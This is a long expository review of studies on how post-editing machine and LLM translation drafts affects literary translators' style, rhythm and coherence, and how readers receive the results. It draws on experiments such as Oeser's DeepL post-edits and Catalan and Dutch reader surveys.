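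| | Draft the editor saw | Translation by another system |
|---|---|---|
| Mean edit rate | 0.426 | 0.517 |
| Median edit rate | 0.379 | 0.500 |
| Share of segments in which the edited text was closer to this version | 55.3% | 23.7% |

In the remaining 21% of segments, the two versions were equally far from the edited text. The editors made more than 40 edits per 100 words on average, but their Hindi was still closer to the draft. Dhaipule and colleagues conclude that editors correct the draft rather than retranslate, and keep its "lexical scaffolding".

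The test assumes that, without a draft, the editors' Hindi would have been about equally similar to both systems' output, which may not be true. The other system was GPT-OSS 120B, a large language model that received a style guide and a list of approved terms with each text. Its Hindi might differ from the editors' for reasons unrelated to the draft. On the other hand, the researchers kept only segments in which the editors had changed the style or punctuation. That presumably removed many segments that the editors had approved unchanged, and that were therefore identical to the draft.

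The draft's vocabulary can also become the standard for judging later translations. Under the style guide, the English word "enter" should be written in Hindi script, but the editors' versions use a more formal Hindi word. A retrained model that follows the guide therefore scores worse when a program compares its output with the old post-edits, even though professional translators preferred its new translations to its earlier ones.

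The Hindi data come from company texts written in a house style, so they don't show how translators of novels work. They do support the view that editors stay close to the particular draft they saw.

### The same chapter, twenty years apart

To tell whether a particular translator still sounds like themselves, researchers need someone whose style is already well documented. Counting features across thousands of segments can't show this. Marion Winters had studied Hans-Christian Oeser's German translations for years, partly by comparing his 1998 version of F. Scott Fitzgerald's *The Beautiful and Damned* with another translator's version from the same year.

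In their experiment with Oeser, Kenny and Winters used Gabriela Saldanha's definition of translator style as a way of translating that people can recognise across several of a translator's works, that distinguishes them from other translators' works, and that neither the author's style nor the grammar of the language can explain. They call the presence of this style in a text the translator's *textual voice*. They also consider voice an ethical matter, because acknowledging that a translator has one means treating the translator as responsible for the words.

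The researchers gave Oeser a DeepL translation of a 1,370-word chapter from the Fitzgerald novel and asked him to make it ready for a publisher without looking at his old version. He worked in Microsoft Word, as he usually would, and no one timed him. They then looked for three known features of his style. He likes to start German sentences with something other than the subject (*inversion*), he makes dialogue sound like real speech, and outside dialogue he often picks a more elevated word than he needs to.

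| English | DeepL | Post-edited, 2019 | From scratch, 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I don't think that's right. | Ich glaube nicht, dass das richtig ist. | Ich glaube nicht, dass das richtig ist. | Ich finde das nicht richtig. |
| He was a relief from younger men… | Er war eine Erleichterung für jüngere Männer… | Er war eine willkommene Abwechslung von den jüngeren Männern… | Nach all den jüngeren Männern war er eine Wohltat… |
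| I think she's cute… | Ich finde sie süß… | Die finde ich süß… | Ich finde sie niedlich… |

DeepL's version of the first line is correct German, and Oeser left it unchanged. His own 1998 version is shorter and closer to how people talk. DeepL mistranslated the second line, making the man a relief *for* younger men. Oeser corrected the mistake and chose a better noun, "a welcome change", but he kept DeepL's structure, with "he was" at the start, whereas his 1998 version opened with "After all the younger men".

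In the third line, by contrast, Oeser reordered DeepL's neutral sentence and replaced "sie" ("her") with the casual "die". The result is more colloquial than his own 1998 translation.

Kenny and Winters found 36 places where Oeser kept something from DeepL that made the text less like him than his 1998 version. In 38 others, he changed DeepL's wording in a way that was typical of him, restoring what he had written in 1998 in 21 places and writing something new in 17. Features typical of him therefore appear in 57 of these places in the 1998 version (36 plus 21) and 38 in the post-edited one, a third fewer. The researchers call this a crude calculation and describe the overall effect as perhaps a slight dampening of his voice.

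Even a third may be too high. The count leaves out places where all three versions share a feature, and including them would make the percentage drop smaller. The researchers also chose this chapter because the 1998 translation was unusually full of Oeser's typical features, so a second translation was likely to have fewer of them, whatever the method.

Oeser himself pointed out another problem, which is that he was twenty years older when he post-edited the chapter. In an interview in Counterpoint, he suggests that the difference might have as much or more to do with "a general impoverishment of my vocabulary". But he also says that a machine draft channels a translator's creative energy along "predefined paths" that may not suit their own way of writing. The experiment can't separate the effects of age and post-editing, because he didn't translate the chapter from scratch again in 2019.

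Oeser's taste may also have mattered. He calls himself a *Wortwörtlichkeitsfanatiker*, a fanatic for literalness, who stays as close to the original as German allows. A literal draft should therefore bother him less than it would most translators. A translator with a freer style might reject more of the draft, or lose more of that style by keeping it.

### A whole novel

The follow-up dealt with some of these problems. A Hamburg publisher had commissioned Oeser to translate Christopher Isherwood's novel *The World in the Evening*. He pasted the book into the free version of DeepL in small portions, which took less than seven hours, and then post-edited the result without telling the publisher. The translation appeared in 2019.

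In *Mark my keywords*, Winters and Kenny (2023) looked for words that were unusually frequent in Oeser's finished text compared with DeepL's draft. They then checked whether those words were typical of his other translations and of German fiction in general. *Customization, Personalization and Style in Literary Machine Translation* (Kenny and Winters, 2024) describes the two collections used for this check. One contains 12 books that Oeser translated between 2016 and 2021, so his age no longer distorts the comparison. The other contains 57 works written in German.

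Their example is "weshalb", a less common word for "why". DeepL never used it in the novel. Oeser used it 19 times, each time in place of the everyday "warum". Here is how often it occurs per 100,000 words:

| Text | "weshalb" per 100,000 words |
|---|---|
| DeepL's draft of the Isherwood novel | 0 |
| Oeser's post-edited version | 18.3 |
| Oeser's 12 other translations | 24.0 |
| Works written in German | 7.2 |

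Oeser had made the same change in the Fitzgerald chapter and commented that it was one of his quirks. The habit persisted in the Isherwood text, which had no instances of the word until he added enough to make it two and a half times as common as in German fiction generally. Winters and Kenny found that his known style could explain almost every word on their list, and they conclude that his edits assert his own style over the machine's.

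The same table is also consistent with a small loss. At his usual rate, Oeser would have written "weshalb" about 25 times in a book of this length instead of 19. His use of the word varies a lot from book to book, so the difference may mean nothing.

The optimistic conclusion of the second study doesn't overturn the first. The words Oeser added to DeepL's draft naturally reflect his preferences, but a list of them can't show which words he would have used if DeepL hadn't offered an acceptable alternative. In the first sentence of the Fitzgerald chapter, for instance, he kept DeepL's plain word for moonlight, "Mondlicht", where in 1998 he had written the poetic "Mondenschein". The researchers could see that loss only because they had the older translation. They couldn't make the same comparison for the Isherwood novel, because nobody has translated it from scratch in Oeser's style.

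In *no one was aware of my doings*, Kenny (2023) prints one passage in all three versions, which gives an impression of how much Oeser changed. The narrator is at a party where several guests are drunk, "boastful and loud and thick-voiced". DeepL translated the last adjective piece by piece as "dickstimmig". Oeser wrote that they spoke "mit schwerer Zunge" (with a heavy tongue), which is what Germans say of drunks. The narrator is "about halfway" to being drunk, which DeepL translated as being halfway along a road and Oeser as being somewhere in an in-between state.

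Oeser left one of the passage's 11 sentences unchanged: "Solange ich nüchtern war, schmollte ich" ("As long as I was sober, I sulked"). It is good German, and he might have written the same sentence without a draft. He also kept "warum" here, although he favours "weshalb", because "weshalb" would sound too formal for the narrator's wife, who is hissing at him to go home.

This fits Oeser's description of the job as "painstaking retranslation", in which he had to rebuild almost every sentence. His case shows that a translator's voice can survive post-editing, but he had translated more than 160 works, has strong and conscious preferences, and was willing to redo nearly everything. It doesn't show how much of a less experienced or less patient translator's voice would survive in editing the same draft.

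### Sounding like yourself

Testing whether post-editing makes different people sound alike also requires more than one translator. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 81 people, although the task was writing in English, not translation. The researchers registered their main hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't choose them to suit the results.

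The participants, recruited online, picked six kinds of text in which their own style mattered to them, such as wedding vows, a eulogy or a letter of apology. They wrote two of the texts alone. For each of the others, they listed a few details, received a draft of about 150 words from an OpenAI model, and edited it until it sounded like them.

To measure style, the researchers used a program that turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts by the same author tend to get similar lists. When they used it to match one of the unaided texts to the same person's other text among 81 candidates, it ranked the right one first only 45% of the time, though guessing would succeed about 1% of the time.

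The table gives the main effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much the scores vary. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Comparison | Size of the difference |
|---|---|
| Editing brought the draft closer to the person's own style | 0.55 |
| Editing moved the draft away from the model's style | 0.41 |
| The edited text was still closer to the model's style than to the person's own | 1.43 |
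| Different people's edited texts were more alike than their unaided texts | 1.42 |
| People rated their edited and unaided texts differently as expressions of their style | 0.01 |

Participants moved the draft towards their own style more than towards other participants' styles, so they did more than make it sound generally human. But an edited text was still more like other people's edited texts than like anything the same person had written unaided.

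Two examples show the range. One participant, writing an apology for shouting at a friend over dinner, changed the American spelling to British and replaced the stiff "causing you pain" with an admission of "causing a bit of a scene in the restaurant to put it mildly!" An AI detector rated the draft as almost certainly written by a model and the edited version as almost certainly not. Another participant, writing wedding vows, replaced "My love" with "My soon to be husband" and altered a few other words, but left most of the promises in the model's draft unchanged. The edited vows were slightly less like the participant's own writing than the draft was.

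The most surprising result is in the last row of the table. On average, people felt that the edited texts represented them as well as the ones they had written alone. Their ratings correlated only weakly with the program's (0.24). Afterwards, 58 of the 81 said they would rather edit a draft than write alone when personal style mattered.

Baumler and colleagues offer two explanations. People may not have noticed what remained of the model's style, perhaps because they were looking for well-known giveaways such as long dashes. Or they may have noticed and not cared, because the program measures habits that they don't consider part of their style. The program may also have underestimated how much of each person's style was in the edited texts, because the researchers had only two unaided texts per person for comparison, and those were on different subjects.

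The findings don't transfer directly to literary translation. The participants weren't working from an original, so they could add a joke or cut a sentence. They also had little at stake, since the details were invented and nobody would receive the apology. Translators have less freedom, but they have usually spent years learning to notice differences in style. Two translations of one story will also resemble each other more than two people's wedding vows do, so a draft has less room to make them more alike. Kolb's post-edited versions of the Hemingway story were hardly more alike than the translations from scratch.

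The gap between felt and measured style still matters for translation, because much of the evidence is what translators say about their own work. Translators who are happy with a post-edited text, like the one in the Vonnegut experiment who expected readers to see no difference, may be as mistaken as the participants were about their vows. Since felt and measured style are only loosely correlated, translators who complain that a text is no longer theirs may be mistaken too.

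People who edit a draft may also judge the finished text by the changes they remember making. Oeser wrote 73 comments next to his edits of the Fitzgerald chapter, and several explain a choice as typical of him. A translator can remember replacing "warum" with "weshalb", but will find it much harder to notice that "Mondenschein" never came to mind because the draft already had "Mondlicht".

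## What happens to rhythm and to the coherence of the whole?

A single word, such as Oeser's "weshalb", is fairly easy to trace from the machine's draft to the finished book, but rhythm is harder because it comes from how the words are arranged. In prose, it depends on sentence length, clause order, repetition, where the stresses fall, and where each sentence ends.

"The old man closed the door and went to bed" ends on a stressed syllable, with the man in bed. "The old man went to bed, having closed the door" reports the same events but pauses at the comma and ends on the door. "He closed the door. He went to bed." is curt. The right choice depends on the surrounding sentences, because a third curt sentence in a row has a different effect from the first.

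The translators of the Vonnegut story said that when they post-edit, they lose *cadence*, the rhythm at the end of a sentence.

### How a sentence ends

In one of the B. J. Novak stories, a woman loves the kind of books "you could buy in stores that also sold things". The English ends on its vaguest word, which is probably the joke. Dutch normally puts the verb last in a clause like this, so a translator has to find another ending. Macken, Ruffo and Daems print three versions, which end like this:

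| Version | Dutch | Literally |
|---|---|---|
| DeepL | …winkels die ook dingen verkochten. | …shops that also sold things. |
| Post-edited | …winkels die ook spullen verkochten. | …shops that also sold stuff. |
| From scratch | …winkels waar ook andere spullen werden verkocht. | …shops where other stuff was also sold. |

The word after "winkels" ("shops") largely determines the sentence's cadence. With "die" ("that"), the shops are the subject of the active verb "verkochten" ("sold"), so the sentence ends on an unstressed syllable. The translator who wrote "waar" ("where") made the shops a place, and that sentence ends with "werden verkocht" ("were sold"), with the stress on the last syllable. Macken, Ruffo and Daems point out that English often makes a thing such as a shop the subject of an active verb, while Dutch does this less.

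In this sentence, the post-editor changed "loved" to "was crazy about", "buy" to "get", and "things" to "stuff". The post-edited sentence is nine edits away from DeepL's, while the version translated from scratch, which happens to share DeepL's first 12 words, is only five away. Yet only the post-edited sentence keeps DeepL's construction and last word.

Correcting word by word can therefore leave the cadence unchanged. "Die" is correct Dutch, so nothing prompts an editor to stop there, and replacing it means rewriting everything after it, including words that were fine. An editor checking whether each word is correct may never consider ending the sentence differently.

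### An opening that changed four times

In Kolb's *Brazilian short prose in German* (2023), the literary translator Melanie Strasser post-edited a DeepL draft of a short text that Lima Barreto wrote in a psychiatric hospital, while a program recorded her keystrokes. Barreto begins by saying that he has been in the hospital, or rather in various parts of it, since the 25th of the previous month. The date comes last in the Portuguese sentence.

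DeepL moved the date forward, to just after "Ich bin" ("I am"). Strasser first put it back at the end, which Kolb says gave the German a somewhat unusual rhythm. Several versions later she opened with the date, then returned to her earlier order, and finally opened with the date again. German puts the verb second in a main clause, so starting with the date moves "I" behind the verb. The sentence then ends with the hospital, as DeepL's version did.

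She also gave up a repetition that the machine had preserved. Barreto's first two sentences start with forms of the same verb, "Estou" and "Estive" ("I am" and "I was"), and DeepL began them with "Ich bin" and "Ich war". Strasser started the second with "Zunächst" ("at first"), which makes the order of events clearer but breaks the parallel. A literal draft can preserve a pattern that a translator, working with or without a machine, would remove.

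Although Strasser had no previous experience of post-editing, she wrote that machine translation "puts me off my own ideas". She was one of the anthology's editors, and she spent at least nine and a half hours on 1,652 words before showing the text to colleagues. Her case shows that a post-editor can rework the rhythm of a sentence, but few commercial jobs allow that much time.

### One sentence at a time

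Working in sentence-long segments makes it hard to skip a line by accident, but a sentence that looks finished on its own can still be wrong for the book.

Repeated words are an obvious example. Barreto keeps using "hospício" (mental hospital). In the first third of the text, DeepL translated it three times as "Hospiz", a place for the dying, and twice as "Irrenhaus" ("madhouse"). It also did the reverse, translating two verbs for being troubled and annoyed both as "stören". An editor who looked only at one "Irrenhaus" sentence would see an acceptable word and could not know that the place had another name a few lines earlier. Strasser corrected "Hospiz" and avoided "stören".

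A character's way of speaking also builds up over many sentences. Novak's story "Rome" is about a man who lives near the city and enjoys mentioning it casually. He says he will "swing by Rome", and he is delighted that Rome is where he buys batteries. Translating any one of these remarks a little too formally would do little damage, but if they were all translated that way, the man would no longer sound as if he were showing off while pretending not to.

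Translators also make up for losses, a technique called *compensation*. If a pun doesn't work in one line, they may add a joke two lines later, where one works in the new language. This is difficult when the later segment seems to need no work, because the reason for changing it is in another segment.

Macken, Ruffo and Daems found a hint of this in the Novak translations. Translators working in Word more often made explicit something that the English sentence leaves unsaid. One, for example, named Rieti, a town from earlier in the story. Those who used segmented software or post-edited more often omitted something. The researchers suggest that people are readier to elaborate when neither segments nor a draft constrains them. The numbers are small, however, and adding information isn't always an improvement.

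Larger segments don't necessarily solve the problem. The translators of the Vonnegut story worked with full paragraphs and still said they lost sight of the whole.

### Sentence length in three ways of working

The best comparison of sentence length uses the full set of Novak translations. In *Impact of translation workflows with and without MT on textual characteristics in literary translation* (Daems, Ruffo and Macken, 2024), 23 professional literary translators each translated all three stories into Dutch, one in Word, one in Trados (the segmented software) and one by post-editing DeepL's draft. The researchers expected the Word versions to differ most from the English.

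The table gives the average number of words per sentence:

| Version | "Rome" | "The Beautiful Girl in the Bookstore" | "They Kept Driving Faster and Outran the Rain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| English original | 10.7 | 13.1 | 10.1 |
| DeepL, unedited | 10.7 | 13.0 | 10.2 |
| Word | 10.7 | 13.1 | 10.5 |
| Trados | 10.5 | 13.3 | 10.4 |
| Post-edited | 10.6 | 13.3 | 10.5 |
| Published translation | 10.1 | 13.9 | 10.8 |

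Translators rarely split or merged sentences, and the way they worked made almost no difference. Across the three stories, they did so five times in Word, four times in Trados and five times when post-editing. Post-editing produced the most varied vocabulary in two of the three stories, whereas Toral found that it slightly reduced variety in other kinds of text.

Daems, Ruffo and Macken did find one trace of machine translation. They used *Burrows's Delta*, a method that is good at telling authors apart by comparing how often texts use the most common words. Most of the post-edited versions grouped with DeepL's translation, but only one version written in Word did. The published translation never grouped most closely with a post-edited one. The most common words include many small ones that hold sentences together, such as "that" and "where", so similar frequencies could partly reflect similar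 constructions, though the method can't confirm this.

In all three stories, the published translation's average differs more from the English than any group's does. Its translators worked for a publisher, while the experiment's participants had a single lab session of four or five hours. Perhaps all the participants, with or without a draft, stayed closer to the original's sentences than they would have with more time.

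Research on students has found a similar result for sentence length. *BlAInded by Fluency* (Scourneau and De Faria Pires, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Schumacher in which students' post-edited texts had about the same average sentence length as their translations from scratch, but followed the original's grammar more closely.

### The sentences an editor called "ugly"

One of the Leiden editors did talk about rhythm. When Dorst and colleagues asked whether any stylistic features had stood out, the editor mentioned short sentences and repetition, saying "this is ugly, but I'll leave it as it is". The editor said these sounded too strange in Dutch, and reported having merged one sentence and "otherwise tried to adapt it".

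The draft's rhythm may have survived here because the editor put up with it. The same person made 320 edits to the three extracts, the second-highest number in the group, so a general reluctance to edit can't be the reason. But the editor blamed the original's American way of writing, not the machine. If the novelist wanted short, repetitive sentences, keeping them may have been right. A translator working from scratch would have faced the same choice, but would have had to write each short Dutch sentence instead of deciding whether to leave it.

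### Does the draft's structure survive editing?

Scourneau and De Faria Pires found that 12 translation students changed the sentence structure of machine-translated drafts more than the vocabulary, the reverse of what we would expect if editors mostly replace words. GPT-5 translated a British newspaper editorial into French twice, once with a plain request and once with instructions to vary the language and avoid copying English structures. Six students edited each draft. A program then scored how much the grammar of each version differed from the English.

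| | Plain draft | Varied draft |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical distance from English, before editing | 0.437 | 0.494 |
| Grammatical distance from English, after editing | 0.462 | 0.477 |
| Variety of vocabulary, before editing | 0.506 | 0.534 |
| Variety of vocabulary, after editing | 0.503 | 0.530 |

The students moved the plain draft away from English grammar and the varied draft slightly towards it, until the two no longer differed significantly in structure. Their vocabulary still differed almost as much as before.

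This counts against the idea that editors can't change a draft's structure, at least in an editorial. But with six texts per group, the test could easily miss a moderate difference. Two versions can also differ equally from the English original while each keeps the order of its own draft. The program compared every text with the original, but a test of cadence would have to compare each text with its draft.

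### Emotional high points

A novel also has a larger rhythm, in which tension rises and falls over several pages. Castaldo, Monti and Castilho (2026) came closest to tracing it in *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation*, using the Italian versions of an extract from Atwood's *Oryx and Crake*. For each of 121 segments, they looked up the words in an Italian dictionary that rates how strongly a word is associated with emotions such as fear and joy, then averaged the ratings. This gave them a curve of emotional intensity across the extract.

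They then took the 20 most intense sentences in the translation from scratch and checked whether each of the other versions was about as intense at the same points. Post-editing brought the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 drafts closer to the translation from scratch but moved the Mistral draft further away. Only the direction of these results is usable, because the table's counts and percentages are inconsistent. For example, it gives 5 out of 20 as 38% instead of 25%. All the percentages would fit a total of 13. Even if the counts are right, the changes involve only one to three sentences.

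Castaldo, Monti and Castilho suggest that the editors were busy correcting mistakes in Mistral's draft, the weakest of the three. They also suggest that GPT-4's fluent draft led editors to make many small improvements, but not at the high points, since GPT-3.5's draft gained more there. Both explanations are plausible but are based on very few sentences.

The method also treats one translation as the correct answer, so another good translator who built up to a different sentence would lose points. Several people contributed to each version, so none of the curves shows how one translator would have shaped the extract. A dictionary of emotional words doesn't measure pace. "He closed the door. He went to bed." would get the same score as the longer sentence, even if it sounds bleaker.

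### What a measure of rhythm would need

None of this research measures rhythm itself, and searches found no study of rhythm in post-edited prose, although one may exist. Average sentence length is a poor substitute. Barreto's original, DeepL's draft and Strasser's final version all have 90 sentences, so a sentence count would not show that Strasser rearranged the opening four times.

Research on poetry offers a better starting point. *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026) measures how much the length of lines varies, because human poets tend to mix long and short lines more than language models do. The measure is the *coefficient of variation*, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. It works for sentences too. Here are three invented passages, each with an average of 10 words per sentence:

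| Sentence lengths, in order | Average | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 3, 22, 4, 11 | 10 | 0.76 |
| 3, 4, 11, 22 | 10 | 0.76 |

The coefficient separates the monotonous passage from the other two, but it can't distinguish a passage that jumps between short and long sentences from one whose sentences get steadily longer. A measure of rhythm would therefore also have to account for sentence order.

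In *Punctuation patterns in Finnegans Wake by James Joyce are largely translation-invariant*, Bartnicki, Drożdż and colleagues (2025) study the distances between punctuation marks, including those that end sentences, throughout Joyce's novel. Its unusual patterns largely survive in Dutch, French, German, Polish and Russian. The researchers describe this as an exception, because a translation's punctuation usually follows the patterns of the new language. A fair test of post-editing would therefore have to compare translations into the same language, not just a translation with its original.

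The test would also need several translators, each working from scratch on some passages and from a machine draft on comparable ones. The passages would have to be much longer than Novak's, which have about 30 sentences each. Researchers would have to record where the stresses fall at the ends of sentences, perhaps by having people read the texts aloud. They would also need listeners who don't know how each version was made to judge the rhythm, since an irregular rhythm can be clumsy as well as expressive.

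Existing quality scores probably wouldn't help in judging rhythm. *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation* (2026) compares human and machine translations of novels and finds that paragraphs with more natural English word order tend to get slightly lower faithfulness scores from an automatic program. The program may give higher scores to translations that keep the original's structure. If so, it would lower a translation's score when the translator moved a clause to improve the rhythm.

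### Drafts made from the whole text

Many of the complaints about coherence come from people who edited the output of systems that translate one sentence at a time. A large language model processes more of the text at once, so it is more likely to use the same name for a hospital throughout.

In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested nine such models on literary texts in seven language pairs. All nine scored higher when translating a whole document than when translating it segment by segment. GPT-5.2 scored 83.4 out of 100 with single segments, 84.7 with paragraphs and 90.0 with documents. So at least some of the incoherence in earlier drafts probably came from systems translating one segment at a time, and post-editors should have less of it to repair in newer drafts.

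The scores are limited evidence about novels. Another language model assigned them based on all kinds of errors, so they don't measure coherence separately. The researchers also split any text longer than about 2,000 words, which is shorter than many chapters. In this experiment, the model couldn't have processed a phrase together with its repetition 200 pages later, though current models can take in far more text.

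Tan and colleagues also had the models revise their own translations. For most models, revising one segment at a time improved the translation more reliably than revising the whole document at once, partly because several models changed very little when given the whole document. But the models could still see the full original and the full draft while revising each segment. If the same is true of people, splitting a novel into sentences may do less harm than hiding the surrounding text.

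A more coherent draft would still give the post-editor a ready-made rhythm. Even if a model with the entire story as context had produced DeepL's sentence about the shops, "die" would be just as correct and just as easy to leave unchanged.

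## Do readers notice the difference?

Someone who buys a translated novel normally reads only one version of it, and many readers give the translation little thought. *To be or not to be*, by Guerberof-Arenas and Toral, cites a study of Goodreads reviews by Haidee Kotze and colleagues, who found that reviewers seldom dwell on the fact that a book is a translation. When they do mention it, the review tends to be negative.

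Researchers give different groups of readers different versions of one story, ask everyone the same questions about the experience, and compare the answers. Asking these readers to judge how creative a translation is would probably tell us little.

### Three scales

The surveys below use three sets of questions, which readers answer on a scale from 1 to 7:

- *Narrative engagement* has 12 items, which Rick Busselle and Helena Bilandzic designed for media studies. They cover how well people follow the story, how closely they pay attention, how far they feel present in its world, and how much they feel for the characters. One item is "I found my mind wandering while reading the story".
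- *Enjoyment* has three items: how much people enjoyed the text, whether they consider it good literature, and whether they would recommend it to a friend.
- *Translation reception* is a set that the researchers wrote themselves, because they knew of no existing scale. It asks, for example, how easy the text was to understand and whether people would like to read more by the same author and translator.

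Readers can answer these questions without having seen another version. If post-editing makes a story duller, readers of the post-edited version should score it lower on average, even if none of them could say why.

### A murder story in Catalan

In *The Impact of Post-editing and Machine Translation on Creativity and Reading Experience*, Guerberof Arenas and Toral (2020) surveyed 88 Catalan readers online in spring 2020. The participants read "Murder in the Mall", a story in which a psychiatric patient tries to kill a nine-year-old girl. As with the later Vonnegut story, two professionals each translated one half from scratch and post-edited the other. Each reader received one of three versions at random.

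| Average score out of 7 | From scratch | Post-edited | Machine only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative engagement | 5.21 | 5.07 | 4.61 |
| Enjoyment | 4.60 | 4.64 | 3.37 |
| Translation reception | 5.27 | 5.17 | 3.85 |

The raw machine translation scored significantly lower than the other two versions on all three scales. The differences between the version translated from scratch and the post-edited version were small and not statistically significant.

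Readers may not have had much to notice. Out of 48 marked passages, a reviewer found 34 creative shifts in the version translated from scratch and 29 in the post-edited one. The post-edited version also had slightly fewer errors (45 compared with 49). The groups were small, so the survey would usually not have detected a real difference in engagement of less than half a point. Half a point is roughly the gap between the post-edited version and the raw machine output.

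Readers' answers to one question do hint that post-editing loses something. When asked whether there were passages they particularly liked, 61% of those who read the translation made from scratch said yes (17 of 28), compared with 43% for the post-edited version (15 of 35) and 36% for the machine translation. The gap between the first two could easily be chance, but it is what we would expect if post-editing produced a readable text with fewer excellent lines.

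### Vonnegut in Catalan and Dutch

Guerberof-Arenas and Toral used the Vonnegut story for the larger survey, published in 2024. They recruited 103 Catalan and 120 Dutch speakers, mostly through reading groups, book sites and universities. Some of the Dutch speakers read the English original.

The researchers compared the versions by rank. To see how this works, imagine lining up all the Catalan readers from the least to the most engaged and numbering them from 1 to 103. The average number for each version is its mean rank, so a higher figure means a better reception. The figures are comparable only within a column:

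| Version | Catalan: engagement | Catalan: enjoyment | Catalan: reception | Dutch: engagement | Dutch: enjoyment | Dutch: reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 65.6 | 62.6 | 62.6 | 58.3 | 58.6 | 51.4 |
| Post-edited | 48.3 | 46.7 | 51.6 | 65.6 | 64.5 | 55.5 |
| Machine only | 41.7 | 46.5 | 41.5 | 45.5 | 48.0 | 29.8 |
| English original | – | – | – | 72.9 | 71.0 | – |

Catalan readers gave the translation from scratch the highest scores on all three scales, though its lead over the post-edited version was statistically significant only for engagement. Those who read the translation from scratch also answered significantly more questions about the plot correctly.

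Dutch readers rated the post-edited version slightly higher on every scale, but none of the differences was statistically significant. With about 30 readers per version, a difference as large as the one in engagement would appear roughly four times in ten even if the two versions were equally engaging.

The scales are also fairly insensitive. Catalan readers enjoyed the post-edited version barely more than the raw machine translation, which had over six times as many error points. In both languages, ratings of how much readers felt for the characters and how present they felt in the story's world did not differ significantly between any of the versions. Readers seem to respond to a father who has to choose which of his children may live, even when the prose is clumsy. If these items don't distinguish a raw machine translation from a professional one, they are unlikely to detect what is lost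 in post-editing.

### Explaining the Dutch scores

Guerberof-Arenas and Toral suspect that Dutch people are so used to reading in English that they like a translation that stays close to it. According to market research cited by Gerrits and Guerberof Arenas, foreign-language books, most of them English, made up a quarter of Dutch book sales in 2024, and 29% of Dutch readers prefer English books to Dutch ones. The high scores for the original also fit this explanation.

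Other results fit this explanation less well. The raw machine translation was more literal than the post-edited version but came last, although its errors may have outweighed any advantage from being literal. The post-edited version also scored a little higher than the English original on four questions, answered by all the Dutch speakers, about how clear and well written the text was. A better test would compare Dutch people who read mostly in English with those who rarely do, or use a story from a language that few Dutch people know. The researchers also call for a test with another source language.

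They also point out that the Dutch participants read more often than the Catalan ones and may be more demanding. That could explain the lower marks from Dutch readers overall, but demanding readers should have objected more to the post-edited text, which had many more errors, than to the version translated from scratch.

The Dutch translators may have been less skilled, since the reviewers thought the Catalan pair did better work. That could explain a smaller lead for the Dutch translation from scratch, but not a reversal, because the same two people also did the post-editing, and the reviewers thought that version looked like the work of amateurs or beginners. Chance remains the simplest explanation for the reversal.

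### What readers would pay

At the end of the survey, the researchers told readers how their version had been made and asked how much they would pay for it. Catalan readers of the version translated from scratch offered significantly more than readers of the post-edited one (a mean rank of 73.3 compared with 44.4), a wider gap than any between those two versions in the table above. In Dutch, where the post-edited version had been ahead, readers offered more for the translation from scratch (70.9 compared with 57.5), but the difference was not significant.

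The text hadn't changed between the questions, so the offers probably reflect what people think of professional translators and of machines as well as what they had just read. Guerberof-Arenas and Toral wonder whether people would have offered as much before they knew.

### Eight readers and an eye tracker

Gerrits and Guerberof Arenas used the same Dutch texts in a pilot study with eight people. Two read each Dutch version, and two read the English original. An eye tracker recorded where their eyes rested and for how long. Afterwards, participants watched a replay of their eye movements and talked about what they had been thinking.

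Readers looked longer at the passages that two professional translators had marked in the English text as needing creativity. Across the three Dutch versions, they looked at each word for an average of 296 milliseconds where the translation contained a creative shift, 288 where it reproduced the English idea or image, and 201 elsewhere. So readers slowed down at Vonnegut's metaphors and invented names whether or not the translator had departed from the original. Researchers usually interpret longer looks as a sign of mental effort, or *cognitive load*.

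This extra effort was greater for the from-scratch translation than for the post-edited one. Gerrits and Guerberof Arenas think it may reflect enjoyment, because the interviews also suggested this. Both readers of the from-scratch translation praised particular solutions, such as a pun linking the name Duncan to the Dutch "dunken" (to dunk). The two who read the post-edited version liked the story but not always the style, and one said that "no Dutch person would have written it like this". They found it hard to say exactly what was wrong, perhaps because the text had few glaring mistakes.

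Eight people are enough to show that readers slow down at creative passages, because each person's reading of those passages is compared with their own reading of the rest. But eight is too few to compare versions. Of the two people who read the English original, one looked at each word about 2.1 times on average and the other 1.0 times, so a difference between two pairs of readers may have nothing to do with the translation. Recording thousands of words makes the measurements of these eight people more precise, but it doesn't make up for the small number of readers.

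Comprehension scores from such small groups can be misleading. The pair who read the raw machine translation averaged 9.5 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for the pair who read the version translated from scratch and 6.5 for the pair who read the post-edited version, so the low post-editing score is weak evidence against post-editing.

The pilot gives reason to be careful with questionnaires. The two people who criticised the post-edited style in conversation still rated that version higher on average for translation reception (5.1) than the other pair rated the translation from scratch (4.4). Some of the readers who gave the high Dutch marks in the larger survey may also have disliked the style.

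The pilot is part of INCREC, a research project on how technology affects literary and audiovisual translation and its audiences. Gerrits and Guerberof Arenas announced a follow-up with more participants, several genres, drafts by large language models, and selected paragraphs instead of a whole story. Searches found no published results from the follow-up.

### Would readers notice if they could compare?

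The professional reviewers of the Vonnegut story easily told the versions apart, and were surprised that the same people had produced both the post-edited version and the one translated from scratch. But unlike the survey's readers, they were literary translators and could compare all three versions with the English original.

In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) paid 15 keen readers, none of them professionals, to read the openings of recent French, Polish and Japanese novels in English, each in a published translation and an AI version. No one post-edited the AI versions, so the results can't show what post-editing does, but they do show what readers are able to notice.

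After reading about 8,000 words of each version, readers preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 comparisons (63%), a result that could be due to chance. They then compared the same texts side by side in passages of about 300 words and preferred the human version in 522 of 772 cases (68%), which was statistically significant. The proportions are similar, so the side-by-side comparison mainly made the result more certain.

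Readers highlighted more than twice as much poor wording in the AI versions as in the human translations, and about a third less wording that they thought especially good. In one passage from Wiesław Myśliwski's *Needle's Eye*, for example, the AI version has "his legs refuse obedience", while the human translator wrote of legs that "won't do what they're told to". One reader found the human translator's wording much easier and more natural.

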